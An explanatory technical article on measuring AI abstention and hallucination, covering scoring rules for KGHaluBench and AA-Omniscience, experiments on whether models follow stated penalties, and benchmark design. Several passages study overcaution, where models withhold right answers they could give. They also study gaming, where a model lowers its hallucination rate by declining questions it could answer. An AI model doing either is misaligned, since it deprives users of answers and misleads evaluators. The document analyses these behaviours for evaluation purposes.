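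A developer could group questions by knowledge level, but the system must assign a new question to a group before anyone knows whether the answer is right. It would need a proxy for knowledge level, such as page views or agreement between samples, and the guarantee would cover groups defined by that proxy rather than by knowledge level.

### What to report for each knowledge level

A report on a model's abstention should give right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions, so that readers can calculate the score for any penalty on wrong answers. Users can judge how far to trust an answer from the error rate among answered questions. The report should also break these numbers down by knowledge level, because easy questions can keep the overall error rate low even when the model gets many hard ones wrong.

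Measuring needless refusals requires a second run in which the model must answer every question. In the example, the model withheld 30 of the 96 right answers it could have given on partly known subjects (31%), compared with 20 of 685 on well-known ones (3%). Some of those refusals may have been sensible, so a researcher should count only those where the model's chance of being right, estimated from repeated attempts, was above the threshold.

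These numbers describe a single threshold, while a risk-coverage curve shows the results at other thresholds too. Each knowledge level should have its own curve, since a combined curve can look good merely because the signal separates well-known subjects from barely known ones. If the curve for partly known subjects is flat, raising the threshold discards the same share of right answers as wrong ones, and the developer needs a better signal.

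A report should also state how abstentions were identified. In Moon's test, a language model grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions. A simple program that read only the first sentence missed more than a third of these, because they did not abstain there.

### Two models with equal scores for knowledge

Results from *KGHaluBench* (February 2026) show why accuracy alone is not enough. The researchers asked 25 models for a short overview of randomly chosen subjects from Wikidata, including three particular facts about each. Software first checked whether the model had declined and, if not, whether its reply broadly matched a description of the subject. For two small models from 2024, the results were:

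| Model | Matched | Did not match | Declined | Non-matching, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 60.2% |

The researchers count replies that do not match as hallucinations, so by their count Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often as Llama, with the same number of successes. They conclude that the two models have equally broad knowledge. The models did show equal knowledge, but Llama may have recognised some of the subjects it declined to describe.

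The two models also did about equally well on details, with about 52% of the requested facts wrong or missing even when a reply matched the subject. Llama's overall accuracy score was still higher, at 28.9% against 19.5%, because the benchmark gives one point out of three for abstaining. Without that point, both models would score between 18% and 19%.

This scoring works poorly for subjects a model has only partly learned. If the model has learned one of the three facts, the best reply states that fact and abstains on the other two. That reply earns one point, the same as abstaining on the whole question or inventing the other two facts.

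A high abstention rate does not make the remaining answers reliable. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of questions, yet half of its other replies failed to match the subject. GPT-5 mini declined 50%, but only 8% of its other replies failed to match.

### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

AA-Omniscience, the test that Reflection used on Beam, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

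The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator contains only questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, which could be a small share of all questions.

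In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page put Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. From these published figures, we can work out the approximate results for two of the models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of full answers | Hallucination rate |
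|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Claude's error rate could be reported as 22%, 24% or 69%, depending on the denominator. Claude gets more questions right than Gemini but also more wrong, so it would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it could answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If it also declines 20 of the questions it had answered correctly, the rate falls to 33%, with the same number of errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from September 2026 listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. A model could achieve that by declining nearly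 every question, so the rate needs to appear beside accuracy.

The test reports results by subject area but not by how well each model knows the facts, so it does not show whether leading models' errors are concentrated in subjects they partly know.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A test can state its penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but this helps only if models adjust to it. Moon tested whether they do, using the same 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training. Moon stated the threshold and its scoring rule in the prompt, then varied the threshold while keeping the questions the same.

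At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% *lowered* abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's confidence stays the same, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. One model version broke this rule on 40% of questions, and the average was 13.5%.

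One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when these two answered questions in the ordinary way, with the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

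Larger commercial models respond more to a stated threshold. Moon reports that four leading models in the case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. GPT-4o also responded to a stated threshold in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Moon's results may therefore not apply to leading models.

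Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned one model on prompts with four thresholds. The model then answered 64% of questions when the threshold was 30%, 27% when it was 50%, and 5% when it was 75%. But when the prompt also included an instruction to reply in a few words, the model answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. Evaluators should therefore test several thresholds and wordings before concluding that a model follows the stated threshold.

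### Comparing models that know different things

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, September 2026) proposes that benchmarks score abstentions separately from wrong answers and report abstention rates for each group of questions, along with measures of calibration and scores at a range of penalties.

The range matters because rankings can change with the penalty. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. o1-preview came first with a penalty of 1 but fell to fifth with a penalty of 2. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions, came first at the higher penalty. Always abstaining would have scored higher than all eight models at both penalties.

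Abstention rates for different groups should be reported with each group's error rate on the questions the model answered. A model might decline more medical questions in Swahili than in English because it has less medical knowledge in Swahili or because it abstains more than necessary in that language. If its Swahili answers are much more accurate than its English answers to equally difficult questions, it is probably declining too often in Swahili.

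Deciding which questions belong in the "unknown" group is harder. Benchmark designers can mark in advance the questions that no model can answer, such as the current time when the model has no clock. But whether a factual question is unanswerable depends on what each model has learned, which Ravikumar calls an open problem for benchmark design. The suggested substitute is to group questions by subject or observed difficulty.

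Such groups contain the same questions for every model, which makes models easy to compare, but the groups may not match what any one model has learned. For example, one model could have partly learned the obscure facts in EHQ-3000 while another has not learned them at all. If the second model declines more of the questions, that may be only because it has learned less.

Sorting questions separately for each model fixes this but makes models harder to compare. A model that knows more will have more obscure questions in its partly known group, so two models' error rates for "partly known" questions are measured on different questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both partly know would remove that difference, but might leave only a few, atypical questions.

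Someone choosing between two models for a particular job should compare them on the same questions, in the mix that users will ask. To test whether partial knowledge makes abstention harder, it is better to sort the questions separately for each model.
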